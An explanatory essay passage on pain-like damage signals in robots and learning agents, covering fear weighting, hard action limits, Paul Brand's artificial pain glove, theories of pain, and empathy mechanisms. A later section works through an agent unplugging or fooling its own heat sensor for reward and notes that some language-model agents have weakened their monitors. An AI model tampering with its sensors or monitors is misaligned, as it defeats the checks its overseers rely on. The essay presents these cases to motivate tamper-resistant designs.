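A robot can also use a damage signal as information, without treating it as punishment. Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues tested this on a simulated two-joint arm from a humanoid robot. The arm had to bring its hand within 10 millimeters of a target. A nociceptive signal came on when a joint entered the outer 10% of its range and grew stronger as the joint approached its mechanical limit.

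The researchers trained one version of the arm with a reward for reaching the target and nothing else. In other versions, they used the signal as a punishment, as an extra input to the neural network, or as both. The table shows how much nociception each arm experienced compared with the arm trained on reward alone:

| Use of the signal | During learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment | 50% more | 23% more |
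| Input | 3% less | 22% less |
| Punishment and input | 27% more | 18% more |

Punishing the arm for straining its joints made it strain them more and learn more slowly. The arm that received the strain signal only as an input did best, although nothing in its reward discouraged strain. Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the extra input helped the arm distinguish similar positions, and that mixing punishment into the reward obscured differences between outcomes.

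The increases during learning are well supported. After learning, no arm showed a statistically significant difference from the reward-only arm, though the arm with the signal as an input experienced significantly less nociception than either punished arm. The punishment was very small, at most 0.1 points compared with a reward of 10, and the researchers had chosen that size and the other settings only for accurate reaching. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against penalties in general. It also included no separate punishment learner. It does show that a designer can give an agent a sense of damage without deciding how much damage should reduce its reward.

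### How much weight should fear have?

Mahajan and colleagues, two of whom also built the model of pain after injury, studied how strongly a separate fear system should influence behavior. In their model, the instrumental system learns the value of each action from rewards and punishments together. The fear system learns only how much punishment to expect in each state, and it pushes the agent toward withdrawal. A weight, ω, between 0 and 1, sets the balance:

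score = (1 − ω) × instrumental value + ω × fear value

Suppose approaching a goal has an instrumental value of +2 and a fear value of −5, and withdrawing scores 0. The agent approaches if the combined score is positive:

| Weight on fear | Score for approaching | Instrumental value needed to approach |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.6 | more than 1.25 |
| 0.5 | −1.5 | more than 5 |
| 0.9 | −4.3 | more than 45 |
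| 1 | −5 | no value is enough |

The researchers compared fixed weights on fear with one that changes with uncertainty. The agent with the changing weight keeps a running average of the size of its prediction errors, which psychologists call Pearce-Hall associability. It multiplies this average by a constant, κ, and caps the result at 1 to get the weight, so fear counts for more when outcomes are surprising.

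With κ at 1, an average surprise of 0.5 gives fear a weight of 0.5. If the average moves a tenth of the way toward each new error, ten steps without a surprise lower the weight to about 0.17. The instrumental value needed to overcome the same fear then falls from 5 to about 1.1. Lowering the weight is reasonable if the instrumental system has learned about the danger by then, but risky if the harm is rare, because a long run of safe steps also reduces surprise, as on the railway track where trains seldom come.

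### Safety and speed in the grid worlds

In the main simulation, the agent crossed a grid to reach a goal worth 1 point, and painful squares subtracted 0.1. One move in ten slipped sideways. Mahajan and colleagues measured safety by the total pain over 1,000 attempts and efficiency by the total number of steps.

A small fixed weight on fear reduced pain. Of the three fixed weights tested, 0.5 was the safest, but the agent needed more steps. At 0.9, the agent did badly on both pain and steps. It avoided crossing the grid so strongly that it wandered for a long time, and because an attempt ended only at the goal, it kept accumulating pain.

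The flexible agent was almost as safe as the agent with a fixed weight of 0.5 and needed far fewer steps. Its weight fell as it learned but settled at about 0.42 rather than zero, because the random slips kept causing surprises. When the researchers moved the goal halfway through training, the flexible agent found it efficiently, while the agent with a fixed weight of 0.5 remained rigid.

The comparison favored the flexible agent because the researchers searched for the settings that gave it the best balance of safety and speed in each environment, but tried only a few fixed weights. They therefore claim only that some flexible setting improves the trade-off. The flexible agent's weight also started at zero, so the agent wasn't cautious until something surprised it, which would be too late for a robot if the first surprise were a fall.

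Before the main training, the researchers also helped the fear system by training it in the same grid with only punishments, so it could learn which moves counted as withdrawal. One reviewer pointed out that an agent would have to face a lot of danger to learn this. The researchers treat this early training as a stand-in for evolution. A robot's designer could do this training in simulation, if the simulator includes the dangers that matter.

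In a T-shaped maze, a fixed weight on fear kept the agent from learning how good a reward was. A small reward lay on the left and a larger one on the right, behind a patch of painful squares. After discounting, the right side was slightly better even with the pain. An agent without fear went to each side about equally often. With higher fixed weights on fear, the agent visited the right side less, so the value of the larger reward hardly spread back to the squares that led to it. As a result, the instrumental system also assigned little value to going right.

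Another simulation modeled chronic pain. The agent started in a painful place and could either stay still or move to escape. With a constant weight on fear, it often stayed still, like the rats that froze at the warning signal, and the pain continued. The agent moved despite the fear signal and reached the goal when the weight was flexible.

### Jellyfish and electric shocks

Mahajan and colleagues also looked for a flexible fear bias in people. In a virtual-reality experiment, 28 healthy volunteers saw jellyfish in four colors and had to touch each one or pull their hand back. For two colors, the correct action prevented a painful electric shock 80% of the time, and the wrong action led to one 80% of the time. For the other two, the chance of a shock was at first 50% whatever the person did. Halfway through the 240 trials, the correct action began to work for those colors too. The volunteers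 received about 89 shocks on average, compared with 120 expected by chance.

Direct tests of the volunteers' choices and reaction times found no significant sign that fear pushed them toward withdrawal or that its influence fell later on. The researchers blame noise in these measures, since a random mistake looks the same as a fearful one. They then compared computer models by how well each predicted data that it hadn't been fitted to. Lower scores are better:

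| Model | Choices only | Choices and reaction times |
|---|---|---|
| Simple learning | 8,202 | 12,539 |
| With a general preference for one action | 7,960 | 12,303 |
| With that preference and fixed fear | 7,948 | 12,296 |
| With that preference and flexible fear | 7,864 | 12,206 |

Adding a general preference, which for most people was for touching the jellyfish, improved the predictions most. Making the fear flexible improved them much more than adding fixed fear, which helped little.

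That result supports a changing bias, but it doesn't establish that uncertainty caused the change. The task only became more predictable, so a bias that faded with time or practice might explain the result equally well. Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter test would also make some outcomes less predictable later. The volunteers' only incentive to touch a jellyfish was avoiding shocks, so the experiment also doesn't show how fear competes with reward.

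### Does a separate fear make the agent safe?

A reviewer of the first version of *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision making* objected, in comments published with the paper, that a weighted mix isn't safe "in any strict sense". The reviewer argued that the agent will choose death if the promised reward is large enough, and that the method might limit total pain but wouldn't prevent sudden destruction. The reviewer suggested ruling out any course of action whose expected harm passes a fixed threshold.

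The researchers replied that separate learning does protect against large rewards, "up to a point, of course", because successful avoidance doesn't overwrite the fear. They agreed that a threshold could work better in some cases, especially for an agent that plans ahead.

Learning punishment separately protects the memory of a harm but doesn't guarantee that the agent will act on it, so both sides are partly right. In the example, no reward can erase the fear value of −5, so the agent still has it when the reward changes. But at a weight of 0.5, an instrumental value of 6 makes the agent approach anyway.

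The same reviewer argued that a single learner with larger punishments would probably behave just as safely. This is true for one choice with a fixed weight, because dividing the score by 1 − ω gives the instrumental value plus ω/(1 − ω) times the fear value. At a weight of 0.5, the agent makes the same choice as one that subtracts an extra penalty of 5. The two agents can behave differently over time, since the fear system has its own memory and its weight can change. Mahajan and colleagues didn't run the comparison, and in the final version they say they aren't arguing that a separate fear system is necessary. They see it as one way a brain could make itself more sensitive to punishment.

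### Rules that reward cannot outbid

Some methods don't weigh harm against reward at all. *On Avoidance Learning with Partial Observability* (Ameloot, 2016) describes an agent with two actions. Action A always gives 1 point. Action B alternates between long runs of 5 points and equally long runs of −10. B loses 2.5 points on average, but an agent that keeps adjusting to recent results never settles on avoiding it. Ignoring future rewards, if the agent's estimate for B starts at −10 and moves a quarter of the way toward each new reward, B overtakes A after five good results.

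Ameloot's alternative, A-learning, uses a yes-or-no signal for harm and ignores reward. The agent perceives each situation as a set of features, such as "stairs ahead". It works as follows:

1. At first, every feature permits every action.
2. When an action leads to harm, the agent permanently removes that action from all the features it perceived at the time.
3. If a situation has no permitted actions left, the agent treats reaching it as harmful too, and removes the action that led there.
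4. After each removal, the agent starts again from a starting point.

In the example, the agent rejects B after the first −10 and never tries it again. Ameloot proves that if some set of feature-action pairs reliably avoids harm, the algorithm never removes any of them. The removals eventually stop, and after that the agent avoids all harm from any starting point where it still has a permitted action. Every harm removes at least one pair, so an agent with 200 features and 5 actions can be harmed at most 1,000 times, which is reassuring for minor injuries but not for fatal accidents.

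The rule has several drawbacks. The agent never retries a rejected action, so one false alarm can rule it out forever. If a robot falls downstairs in bright sunlight, it stops treating either stairs or sunlight as permission to drive forward. If every action carries a tiny risk, the removals can continue until no action is permitted and the robot stops working. Someone also has to rescue the robot when it gets stuck. A period without removals doesn't guarantee that they are over.

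Hard limits on an agent's actions leave it freer to pursue reward. In *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping*, Pham, De Magistris and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to predict which actions are safe in each state. The agent learns from reward as usual, but the system corrects its unsafe actions, much as the safety filter of Yun and colleagues does. If a robot near a wall selects a speed of 1 meter per second and the limit is 0.4, the system reduces the speed to 0.4. A larger reward could change the speed the robot selects, but it couldn't raise the limit.

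The network learns these limits from examples of actions that left the agent able to recover and actions that made failure inevitable. Unlike Yun and colleagues' filter, it needs no model of the robot's motion. In simulated tasks with obstacles, agents with learned limits earned more reward after less training. Pham and colleagues wanted to avoid choosing a collision penalty, but their method needs examples of failure, which most robots would have to collect in simulation. A wrong limit is also harder to overcome than a wrong penalty. If the network mistakenly marks the only way out of a burning room as unsafe, the robot won't take it, however large the reward for escaping.

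A designer could combine a separate punishment learner with a hard limit. Suppose the agent in the earlier example must withdraw whenever the fear value is below −4, and otherwise weighs fear against reward. It would withdraw at −5 however large the reward, but could still accept a harm of −3 if the reward were worth it. Ten harms of −3 could add up to serious damage, so the designer might also need a limit on the total, such as the one that Lagrangian methods try to enforce. The threshold also depends on an accurate estimate of harm, because it wouldn't make the agent withdraw from a deadly hazard that it rated at −3.9. But an agent that stores only the sum of rewards and punishments can't apply such a rule, because it has no separate estimate of harm.

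## Can reward, or the agent itself, overrule the signal?

A separate estimate of harm protects an agent only if the agent acts on it. Animals often don't act on pain when the reward is large enough, and in an emergency their brains can reduce the pain itself. People can also switch pain off, as one patient did with an artificial pain system that engineers had built to protect him.

### Shocks as the price of food

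In *Risk reshapes amygdala representation of choice* (2025), hungry mice chose between two squares on a touchscreen, one that gave 20 microliters of flavored milk and one that gave 5. After about 13 sessions without shocks, the mice chose the larger drink more than 90% of the time. The researchers then added a mild foot shock to half of the larger drinks, and later to three quarters of them. The mice chose the larger drink less often and took longer to decide. On average, a mouse got 30 extra microliters of milk for each shock at the 50% risk, and 20 at the 75% risk.

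Animals also differ in how much pain they will accept. *Age-Related Changes in Risky Decision Making and Associated Neural Circuitry* (Orsini, Pyon and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 38 male rats chose between one food pellet and two. The two pellets came with a chance of a shock, which rose from 0 to 100% in steps of 25 percentage points. Rats aged 24 months avoided the risk more than rats aged 6 months, and neither greater sensitivity to shocks nor a weaker appetite explained the difference.

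Wiech and Tracey describe a similar trade-off in the human brain. When volunteers chose between sums of money that came with shocks, a region that tracks expected reward responded less if the shock was likely to be strong. The brain seems to weigh pain against reward, much as an artificial agent weighs a penalty.

A minority of rats keep seeking cocaine even when it brings shocks. In *Neurobehavioral Precursors of Compulsive Cocaine Seeking in Dual Frontostriatal Circuits*, rats learned to work for cocaine for 15 minutes at a time, and then began to receive mild foot shocks for doing so. The researchers classed 18% of the rats as high in persistence, 41% as intermediate and 41% as low. The most persistent rats received more shocks than the others even in the first 15 minutes of a session, before they had taken any cocaine that day, so the drug's immediate effects can't explain their persistence.

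Punishment seems to deter rats less after long cocaine use. *Neural and psychological mechanisms underlying compulsive drug seeking habits and drug memories* describes an experiment in which 20% of rats kept responding for cocaine despite shocks after 100 days of use, but not after 40 days. In another experiment, every rat with only a brief history of use stopped seeking the drug once seeking it could bring a shock.

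The persistent rats may value cocaine more than they dislike the shocks. But *Punishment resistance for cocaine is associated with inflexible habits in rats* suggests another explanation. A habit is a response that an animal makes without considering the outcome, and normally the animal drops it when punishment begins. If a rat can no longer drop the habit, it persists because it has stopped comparing the reward with the shock, not because the reward outweighs the shock.

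### When the brain reduces pain

*Pain the Gift Nobody Wants* (1993), the surgeon Paul Brand's memoir with Philip Yancey, gives the example of a girl who scrapes her knee during a race. She may finish without looking at it and feel pain only when the excitement is over. Her knee sends much the same signals all afternoon, but the spinal cord and the base of the brain can hold them back. The body also makes its own painkillers, endorphins.

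Hunger can reduce lasting pain. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Being Hungry Shuts Off Perception of Chronic Pain*, neuroscientists traced this effect to about 300 brain cells. In hungry animals, these cells suppressed the lingering pain of inflammation but left the response to new, acute pain intact. Penn Today, the university's news site, reports that one of the researchers, Nitsan Goldstein, later found that thirst and fear also reduce lasting pain. Hunger, thirst and fear reflect urgent needs, so the findings don't show that a tempting reward would reduce pain in an animal that was well fed and safe.

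An animal needs this kind of override because the danger of resting changes. Suppose an animal with an infected paw has enough fat to survive five days without food. On the first day, lying still does it little harm, while walking would slow its healing. By the fifth day it will starve unless it walks to find food, so no fixed level of pain is right for both days. Fear raises the same problem. *NPY-mediated synaptic plasticity in the extended amygdala prioritizes feeding during starvation* explains that a starving animal has to become less fearful if the only food is in a dangerous place.

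Acute pain is different because it warns of damage the animal can still prevent. A hungry animal with a sore paw gains nothing by stepping on a thorn, so it makes sense that hunger doesn't suppress this warning.

### Pain that doesn't matter

People with pain asymbolia notice pain but don't mind it. Wiech and Tracey report that these patients often have severe injuries, partly because they don't protect their wounds.

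Surgery can produce a similar state. In *A possible evolutionary function of phenomenal conscious experience of pain* (2021), Kolodny, Moyal and Edelman describe patients whose surgeons removed a part of the brain called the anterior cingulate cortex to treat unbearable chronic pain. Afterwards, the patients said they still felt the pain but it no longer bothered them. Gwern Branwen's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* notes that some people say the same after taking morphine for pain that has already begun.

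Gwern also describes the reverse case, a German stroke patient who could no longer feel heat normally on one side of the body. Strong heat on the arm felt "clearly unpleasant" to the patient, who wouldn't call it burning or even slight pain. Detecting a harm and being bothered by it therefore depend on at least partly separate processes.

When someone overrides pain in the ordinary way, the pain still counts against the action, but something else counts for more. In asymbolia, pain hardly counts at all, so even a trivial reason is enough to carry on. A machine can fail in the same way if its sensor reports damage correctly but the report has no effect on which actions it chooses.

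### Brand's artificial pain

Brand treated people with leprosy at a hospital in Carville, Louisiana. The disease had destroyed the nerves in their hands and feet, so they injured themselves constantly. He applied for a grant to develop "A Practical Substitute for Pain", which would also serve people with diabetes or congenital insensitivity to pain. The National Institutes of Health funded the project. Brand writes that the agency had received many proposals to reduce pain but never one to create it.

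Engineers at Louisiana State University made the sensors, metal disks smaller than a shirt button. Pressure changed a disk's electrical resistance and triggered a current. Brand's team fitted several disks into a glove and a sock, because patients had the most trouble with their fingertips and soles. One engineer joked that healthy people would want the device too, since it would give them the good parts of pain without the bad.

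Choosing the alarm level was difficult. The alarm had to go off when someone gripped broken glass, but not when they gripped a fork or made an occasional jump over a puddle. After many compromises, the team settled on fixed levels of pressure and temperature.

The hardware was also poor. Disks wore out or corroded after a few hundred uses, and short circuits set off false alarms. Each disk cost about $450, and one long walk around the grounds could ruin a $2,000 sock. Patients couldn't wear the glove for hammering or raking leaves, the jobs Brand wanted to make safe. They soon worried more about protecting the sensors than protecting themselves.

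The team's first warning was a sound from a device like a hearing aid. It hummed at normal pressures, buzzed at slight danger and made a piercing noise at real danger. A patient turning a screwdriver too hard would hear the noise, decide the glove was giving another false signal, and keep turning. Blinking lights failed for the same reason. Pfeiffer, Rhode and Fabric's *An experimental device to provide substitute tactile sensation from the anaesthetic hand* (1969) had described a comparable device, whose tone changed pitch with the pressure at the finger.

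Brand's colleague at the university, Professor Tims, concluded that the signal would have to hurt. One of Tims's students built a battery-powered coil that gave a harmless but painful shock. Leprosy bacteria grow best in the cooler parts of the body and usually spare the armpit, so the team taped the coil there. Some volunteers dropped out. Those who stayed tended to resent the shocks as punishment for breaking rules, rather than see them as warnings that a hand was in danger.

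Brand gave up hope while watching Charles, one of his most conscientious volunteers, repair a motorcycle. Charles was straining at a rusted bolt with a wrench when the coil shocked him, and he jerked back. He thought for a moment, reached under his arm and disconnected a wire. Then he forced the bolt loose and reconnected the wire.

The most elaborate glove had twenty sensors and cost nearly $10,000. Brand abandoned the project after five years and more than a million dollars. "Any system that allowed our patients freedom of choice was doomed," he writes. He concluded that pain protects people because it is unpleasant and because they can't switch it off.

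The evidence for the second part of that conclusion is stronger. The shock made Charles stop, and it failed only when he disconnected it. The sounds and lights failed in a system that patients had already learned to distrust, so a reliable painless warning might still be useful. Brand never tried a warning that patients couldn't ignore, such as one that locked a power tool. He describes only one patient disconnecting the coil, although in Gwern's retelling several do.

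Another of Brand's patients, Pedro, had some success with information alone. He had lost feeling in his left hand except for a nickel-sized spot on the palm. He used the spot to test a cup of coffee before picking it up, and kept the hand free of damage for fifteen years. Unlike Charles, he could feel the danger in the hand itself, and he rarely got a false alarm.

People can sometimes block natural pain too. Brand describes the basketball player Bob Gross, whose team doctor injected a strong painkiller into his injured foot before a game. During the game, a bone in his ankle broke with a snap that people heard across the arena, and Gross ran up and down the court twice more before he collapsed.

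### Two explanations of why pain hurts

A self-driving car can learn to avoid collisions without any apparent feeling, so it isn't obvious why animals need pain to be unpleasant. Gwern's answer starts from two kinds of learning. Natural selection depends on whether an animal survives and reproduces, which is an accurate test but far too slow to guide a single life. The brain learns much faster, but partly from its own predictions, which may be wrong. Similarly, a company's managers can pursue whatever internal targets they like, but the company goes bankrupt if those targets are bad enough.

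On this view, pain is a ground truth, a measure of bodily damage that the brain's faster learning must take into account but must not be able to edit. Gwern discusses an imaginary mind that feels pleasure while running across burning sand toward water, because running is the right thing to do. Suppose the water is worth 50 points and the run takes ten steps. If the pain of each step subtracts 3 points, the mind expects to gain 20 and sets off. If it finds no water, it has lost 30 points and has good reason to change its plans. But if it could turn each step into a pleasure worth 1 point, it would finish 10 points ahead even without water, despite its burned feet, and might run again the next day.

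Kolodny and colleagues propose that pain keeps competing parts of the brain honest. They build on a theory of animal signals in which a costly signal is hard to fake. A peacock's huge tail is a burden that only a healthy bird can afford, so a peahen can trust it as a sign of quality. Within one brain, they suggest, separate processes promote different plans, and each process bids for control of the body:

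1. Each process has an account that reflects how much confidence its plan has earned.
2. In a difficult situation, the brain charges every bidder the same cost, and the animal feels this cost as pain.
3. Processes with large balances can afford to bid, and usually win.
4. A good outcome refills the winner's account, while a bad one leaves it poorer.

Suppose you are carrying a pot that turns out to be very hot. One process promotes dropping it and another promotes carrying it to the stove. If the carrying plan has a balance of 20 and each attempt uses 6, it can go ahead. After three attempts that end badly, its balance is 2, which is too low to bid again. An overconfident plan therefore loses its influence, even if its predicted reward is always large.

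Both theories are consistent with people sometimes overriding pain. Gwern accepts that people push through it to get vaccinated, or even to saw off a trapped hand, and Kolodny and colleagues expect a well-funded plan to do the same. Cocaine could mislead the system that either theory describes. The drug delivers the reward that the rat predicted, so the rat has no disappointment to learn from, and it could also fill the account of a harmful plan. Neither theory explains why only about a fifth of rats persist.

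Hunger's effect on pain is harder for Gwern's theory to explain, because here the brain does turn pain down. Wiech and Tracey report that people's goals and beliefs also change how much pain they feel, so it would still be too strict to say that inherited circuits can adjust pain but an animal's own conclusions can't. At most, the evidence supports the claim that the fast learner has limited access to the signal.

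Pain control is awkward for the bidding theory too. If hunger reduces pain, the plan to find food incurs a smaller penalty just when its bid is highest. Kolodny and colleagues allow for this, and suggest that such reductions help strong plans achieve long-term goals. But the theory is difficult to disprove if the brain can both impose the penalty and sometimes waive it.

Asymbolia doesn't settle the matter either, because both theories predict that people who don't mind pain will injure themselves, and so does the simpler idea that pain has to motivate people in order to protect them. Kolodny and colleagues argue that the hurt must do something beyond motivating, since a program can have motivation without feeling. But patients with asymbolia seem to lose the hurt and the motivation together, so studying them can't show what the hurt adds.

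Charles's shock hurt, but it failed because he could disconnect it. This fits Gwern's emphasis on a signal that the learner can't edit. It is less clear what the bidding theory would predict. Kolodny and colleagues predict that brain circuits store each plan's confidence separately from its expected reward, and that adding pain-like penalties to an artificial agent will improve its performance. Researchers could test both predictions, but their paper doesn't. Kolodny and colleagues also concede that a direct link from damage to suppressing a bad plan might work as well as felt pain, which evolution may have found first.

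### Outbid, disabled or fooled

An artificial signal can fail in three ways, and a fix for one may not help with the others. A larger reward can outweigh the signal even when it works properly. Someone can disable it, as Charles did. Or its sensor can be fooled, so that the signal indicates safety while the harm continues.

A hard limit on the agent's actions prevents reward from overruling the signal, whereas a larger penalty or a greater weight on fear would only increase the reward needed to overrule it. Some flexibility is still useful, and the hunger experiments suggest where to allow it. An urgent task could reduce a robot's caution about an old fault, such as a worn wheel, but not its response to new damage that the robot could still prevent.

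Larger penalties can make tampering more attractive. Suppose the vacuuming robot with the faulty motor earns 5 points each time it cleans a thick rug and loses 3 for overheating, so ten cleanings earn it 20 points. If it can unplug its heat sensor and loses only 2 points for doing so, ten cleanings earn it 48, which is 28 more. If the designer raises the penalty to 8, the robot stays off the rug while the sensor works and earns nothing, so unplugging the sensor now gains it the full 48 points. The gain stays at 48 even if the penalty rises to 8,000.

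The designer could add a penalty for tampering with the signal, but a large enough reward could outweigh it, and the penalty works only if something detects the tampering. It is safer to put the sensor, its wiring and the record of its readings where the agent can't change them. The designer can also treat a missing signal as danger. If the motor gets power only while the sensor sends normal readings, unplugging the sensor stops the motor. Software monitors also need to be out of the agent's reach, since some agents built on language models have already weakened the programs that monitored them.

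People disable signals too. An owner whose robot stops for every dark rug may tape over the sensor, so reducing false alarms also helps prevent tampering. Brand's patients might have trusted the glove more if it had given fewer false alarms.

The robot can fool a sensor without disconnecting it. It might learn to park under an air conditioner that cools the heat sensor but not the motor, because its reward depends on the sensor's reading. A designer can make this harder by measuring the same harm in several ways, such as temperature, current and wheel speed. It also helps to keep one of those measurements out of the reward and use it only for checking, because training then never directly rewards the agent for lowering that reading.

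A sensor can also miss harm when nothing tricks it, because damage may build up from loads that are harmless one at a time. Brand tested this by having a machine tap his finger with a tiny hammer. On the first day he felt tenderness only after about 1,000 taps, on the second after far fewer, and on the third he felt pain almost at once. His finger had become more sensitive as the strain added up, which a disk with a fixed alarm level couldn't do.

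People with normal feeling, unlike patients with a Charcot foot, also change how they walk or run to spare a strained foot. When a physical therapist ran eight miles around the hospital corridors in socks, dye capsules in a test sock showed that his weight kept shifting to different parts of the foot. A robot could do the same by keeping a running total of the strain on each part, lowering the alarm threshold as the total grows, and spreading the work among its parts.

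Outside inspection can catch both disabled and fooled sensors. Surgeons at Carville carried out 27 amputations in the six years before the staff began a campaign against injuries, which included teaching patients to care for wounds, and none in the next few years. At a diabetes clinic in Atlanta, amputations fell by half after the staff began asking patients to take off their shoes and socks at every visit. These checks didn't depend on the patient noticing anything. Brand reports no comparison groups, so other changes may explain some of the decline.

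### If a signal had to hurt

If Brand was right that a warning must be unpleasant, and the same were true of machines, engineers would have to make a robot suffer to protect it. Kolodny and colleagues quote the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who has suggested that truly intelligent behavior requires suffering. They also cite Agarwal and Edelman, who argue that AI systems can work well without suffering and that designers should not build it in.

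Others worry that designers might create suffering unintentionally. Gwern quotes Brian Tomasik, who proposes training artificial agents with rewards instead of punishments, as people increasingly do with dogs and horses. But Tomasik notes that if an agent's lifetime is fixed, adding a constant to every reward can remove the negative numbers without changing the agent's behavior, and it would be absurd if that turned suffering into happiness. He suggests that what matters is whether the agent is avoiding or seeking something, but this is unclear for a program that balances a pole, because it could be seeking a balanced pole or avoiding a fallen one.

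A skeptic can reply that a negative number is not an experience. Kolodny and colleagues take a middle position, holding that feeling depends on how a system's internal states change over time, so a pain-like penalty might or might not hurt, depending on how the machine implements it. *The value of consciousness* (2025) proposes that feelings evolved to give an animal a rough measure of how good or bad a state is for it, which leaves open whether a machine could get the same information without feeling.

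Brand's experience isn't good evidence that a robot's signal would have to hurt. He needed a painful signal because his patients could ignore any other kind, and nobody could wire their hands to stop. An engineer can wire a heat sensor to cut a motor's power directly. The moral question is harder to avoid for an agent that has to weigh its own damage against other goals, as a hungry animal does. Kolodny and colleagues urge caution in testing their theory on artificial agents because they don't know whether the penalty can work without the pain.

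## Can a signal modelled on pain protect other people?

Pain protects only the body that feels it, but AI safety is mostly concerned with harm to other people. A delivery robot penalized only for damage to itself would receive no penalty for knocking over a child if the collision left the robot undamaged. However, some animals also avoid actions that hurt others, and this aversion is the closest biological equivalent to the signal a designer would need.

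### Rats that spare a neighbor

Hernandez-Lallement, Attah and colleagues put two rats in neighboring compartments separated by a perforated, transparent wall in *Harm to Others Acts as a Negative Reinforcer in Rats* (2020). One rat could press either of two levers for a sugar pellet, and one lever took about twice as much force as the other. The researchers recorded which lever the rat preferred, then made that lever also give the neighbor a one-second shock to the feet. The rats pressing the levers had felt four such shocks beforehand.

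Of 24 rats whose preferred lever shocked a neighbor, 9 clearly moved away from it, using it 25 to 80% less. Another eight rats had neighbors that received the same sequences of shocks at moments unrelated to the lever presses, and none of those eight switched. The rats that switched were therefore reacting to the link between their own action and the harm, not just to the sight of a distressed neighbor.

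A larger reward could outweigh this aversion. When the harmful lever gave two pellets and the harmless one gave one, 3 of 7 rats still switched to the harmless lever. When the harmful lever gave three, none of 11 did. Habit also weakened the aversion. After about 480 extra practice trials, a group of 21 rats showed no significant switching, much as habit may keep some rats working for cocaine despite shocks. *Exploring rodent prosociality* describes a later experiment by Hess and colleagues in which the harmless lever gave no food and female rats delivered more shocks than males. Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues had found no difference between the sexes.

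The aversion seems to use some of the brain's pain circuitry. In *Emotional Mirror Neurons in the Rat's Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, Carrillo, Han and colleagues (2019) found cells in this region that respond both when a rat is in pain and when it sees another rat receive shocks. Surgeons removed the same region in some patients with unbearable pain, who still felt the pain afterwards but no longer minded it. When Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues silenced the region with a drug in 11 rats, the rats switched less than 12 others given salt water. The drug might also have made the rats less flexible in general. A test with food rewards found no sign of this, but it included only 13 rats.

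These results don't show that rats want to help each other. The rat at the lever may simply find its neighbor's reaction unpleasant or fear for its own safety. Rats also switch levers to avoid loud noise and bright light. The difference matters to a designer because an agent that only reduces its own discomfort could do so by looking away instead of helping.

### What people charge for a stranger's pain

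People can put a price on someone else's pain. Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2014), in *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making*, had volunteers choose between different amounts of money and different numbers of painful electric shocks. The person choosing always got the money, but the shocks went either to that person or to an anonymous stranger. Oxford University's *Most people would rather profit by harming themselves instead of others* gives the average prices for the 80 pairs of participants, in British pence:

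| Choice | Shock to self | Shock to stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Money given up to prevent one shock | 20p | 40p |
| Money needed to add one shock | 30p | 50p |

The choices were secret, and the researchers carried out one of them at the end, so the shocks and the money were real. The same people gave only about 20% of their winnings to charity, so their concern for strangers depended on what was at stake.

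Later studies found the same effect and some limits to it. Volz, Welborn and colleagues (2017), in *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making*, confirmed that people give up more money to spare others than themselves, but found them unwilling to take shocks so that someone else could profit. In *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference*, Zhang, Ni and Li (2025) found that their 80 volunteers protected strangers more than themselves when the shocks would earn them money, but not when the shocks would save them from losing it. In a second study, the hormone oxytocin restored the greater protection of strangers, and people who received it were more likely to see the task as harming someone.

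Zhang and colleagues describe such choices with a formula in which a person accepts extra shocks if

(1 − κ) × extra money − κ × extra shocks > 0

The person's aversion to the harm is κ, a number between 0 and 1. The break-even price of a shock is κ/(1 − κ) in pounds, so a person with a κ of 1/3 has a break-even price of 50p and will refuse £4 for giving a stranger ten shocks but accept £6. Concern for others can therefore be stronger than concern for oneself and still be outweighed by enough money, just as a penalty can be outweighed by enough reward.

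### Seeing a need and acting on it

An agent can detect another's need without doing anything about it. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, showed this with two simulated agents, only one of which could reach food. Each agent's energy was either high or low, with a 10% chance of falling from high to low at each step. The agent with the food could eat it or pass it to its partner. It earned reward by reducing its "drive", a measure of need that was about 0.05 at high energy and 3.00 at low energy.

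The researchers let some agents observe the partner's energy. For others, they added half of the partner's drive to the agent's own, a link they call coupling. Suppose the agent has high energy and the partner has low energy:

| Action | Own expected drive | Partner's drive | Total without coupling | Total with coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.05 | 1.55 |
| Pass | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

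Passing the food gives the agent a 10% chance of low energy, so an uncoupled agent eats it. A coupled agent is much better off passing it. If both agents have low energy, a coupled agent eats first because its partner's need counts half as much as its own.

In the experiments, agents that could only observe their partner rarely shared food. Coupled agents kept both themselves and their partner alive, and those that could also see the partner's energy passed food more selectively. *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* (Sanyal, 2026) reports the same result with a different kind of agent, which helped only when the partner's distress affected its own regulation. But when the agents used up energy faster, coupling no longer guaranteed a rescue.

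An uncoupled agent resembles a patient who notices pain but doesn't mind it. Coupling, though, is little more than a penalty for the partner's need. The designers chose that penalty's weight, and in the food-sharing example the agent would have kept eating at any weight below 0.1.

Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Emotional Empathy Mechanisms*, used simulated nerve cells to couple one agent's emotions to another's. When the agent has an emotion, it also expresses it outwardly, and the network strengthens the connection between the emotion and the expression. If the agent later sees the same expression in another agent, that connection activates its own emotion cells. Negative emotion then lowers a simulated dopamine signal, which gives the agent a reason to help. In rescue tasks, agents with more empathy more readily interrupted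 their own work. But the researchers also added a factor that put helping ahead of self-interest, so the results don't show that shared emotion alone would be enough.

### Judging another's place by one's own experience

Outside a simulation, an agent can't read another's energy or reward, so it has to estimate them. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, did this by having the agent imagine changing places. It learns the value of its own situations as usual, then applies those values to the other's position:

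empathic value = β × own value + (1 − β) × value in the other's place

The number β sets how selfish the agent is. Suppose that if a robot bumps into a cat, the robot's position has a value of 100 and the cat's position has a value of 0, while if it steps aside, the values are 90 and 80. At a β of 1, only the robot's own value counts, so it bumps into the cat. At 0.5, both values count equally, so bumping scores 50, stepping aside scores 85, and the robot steps aside.

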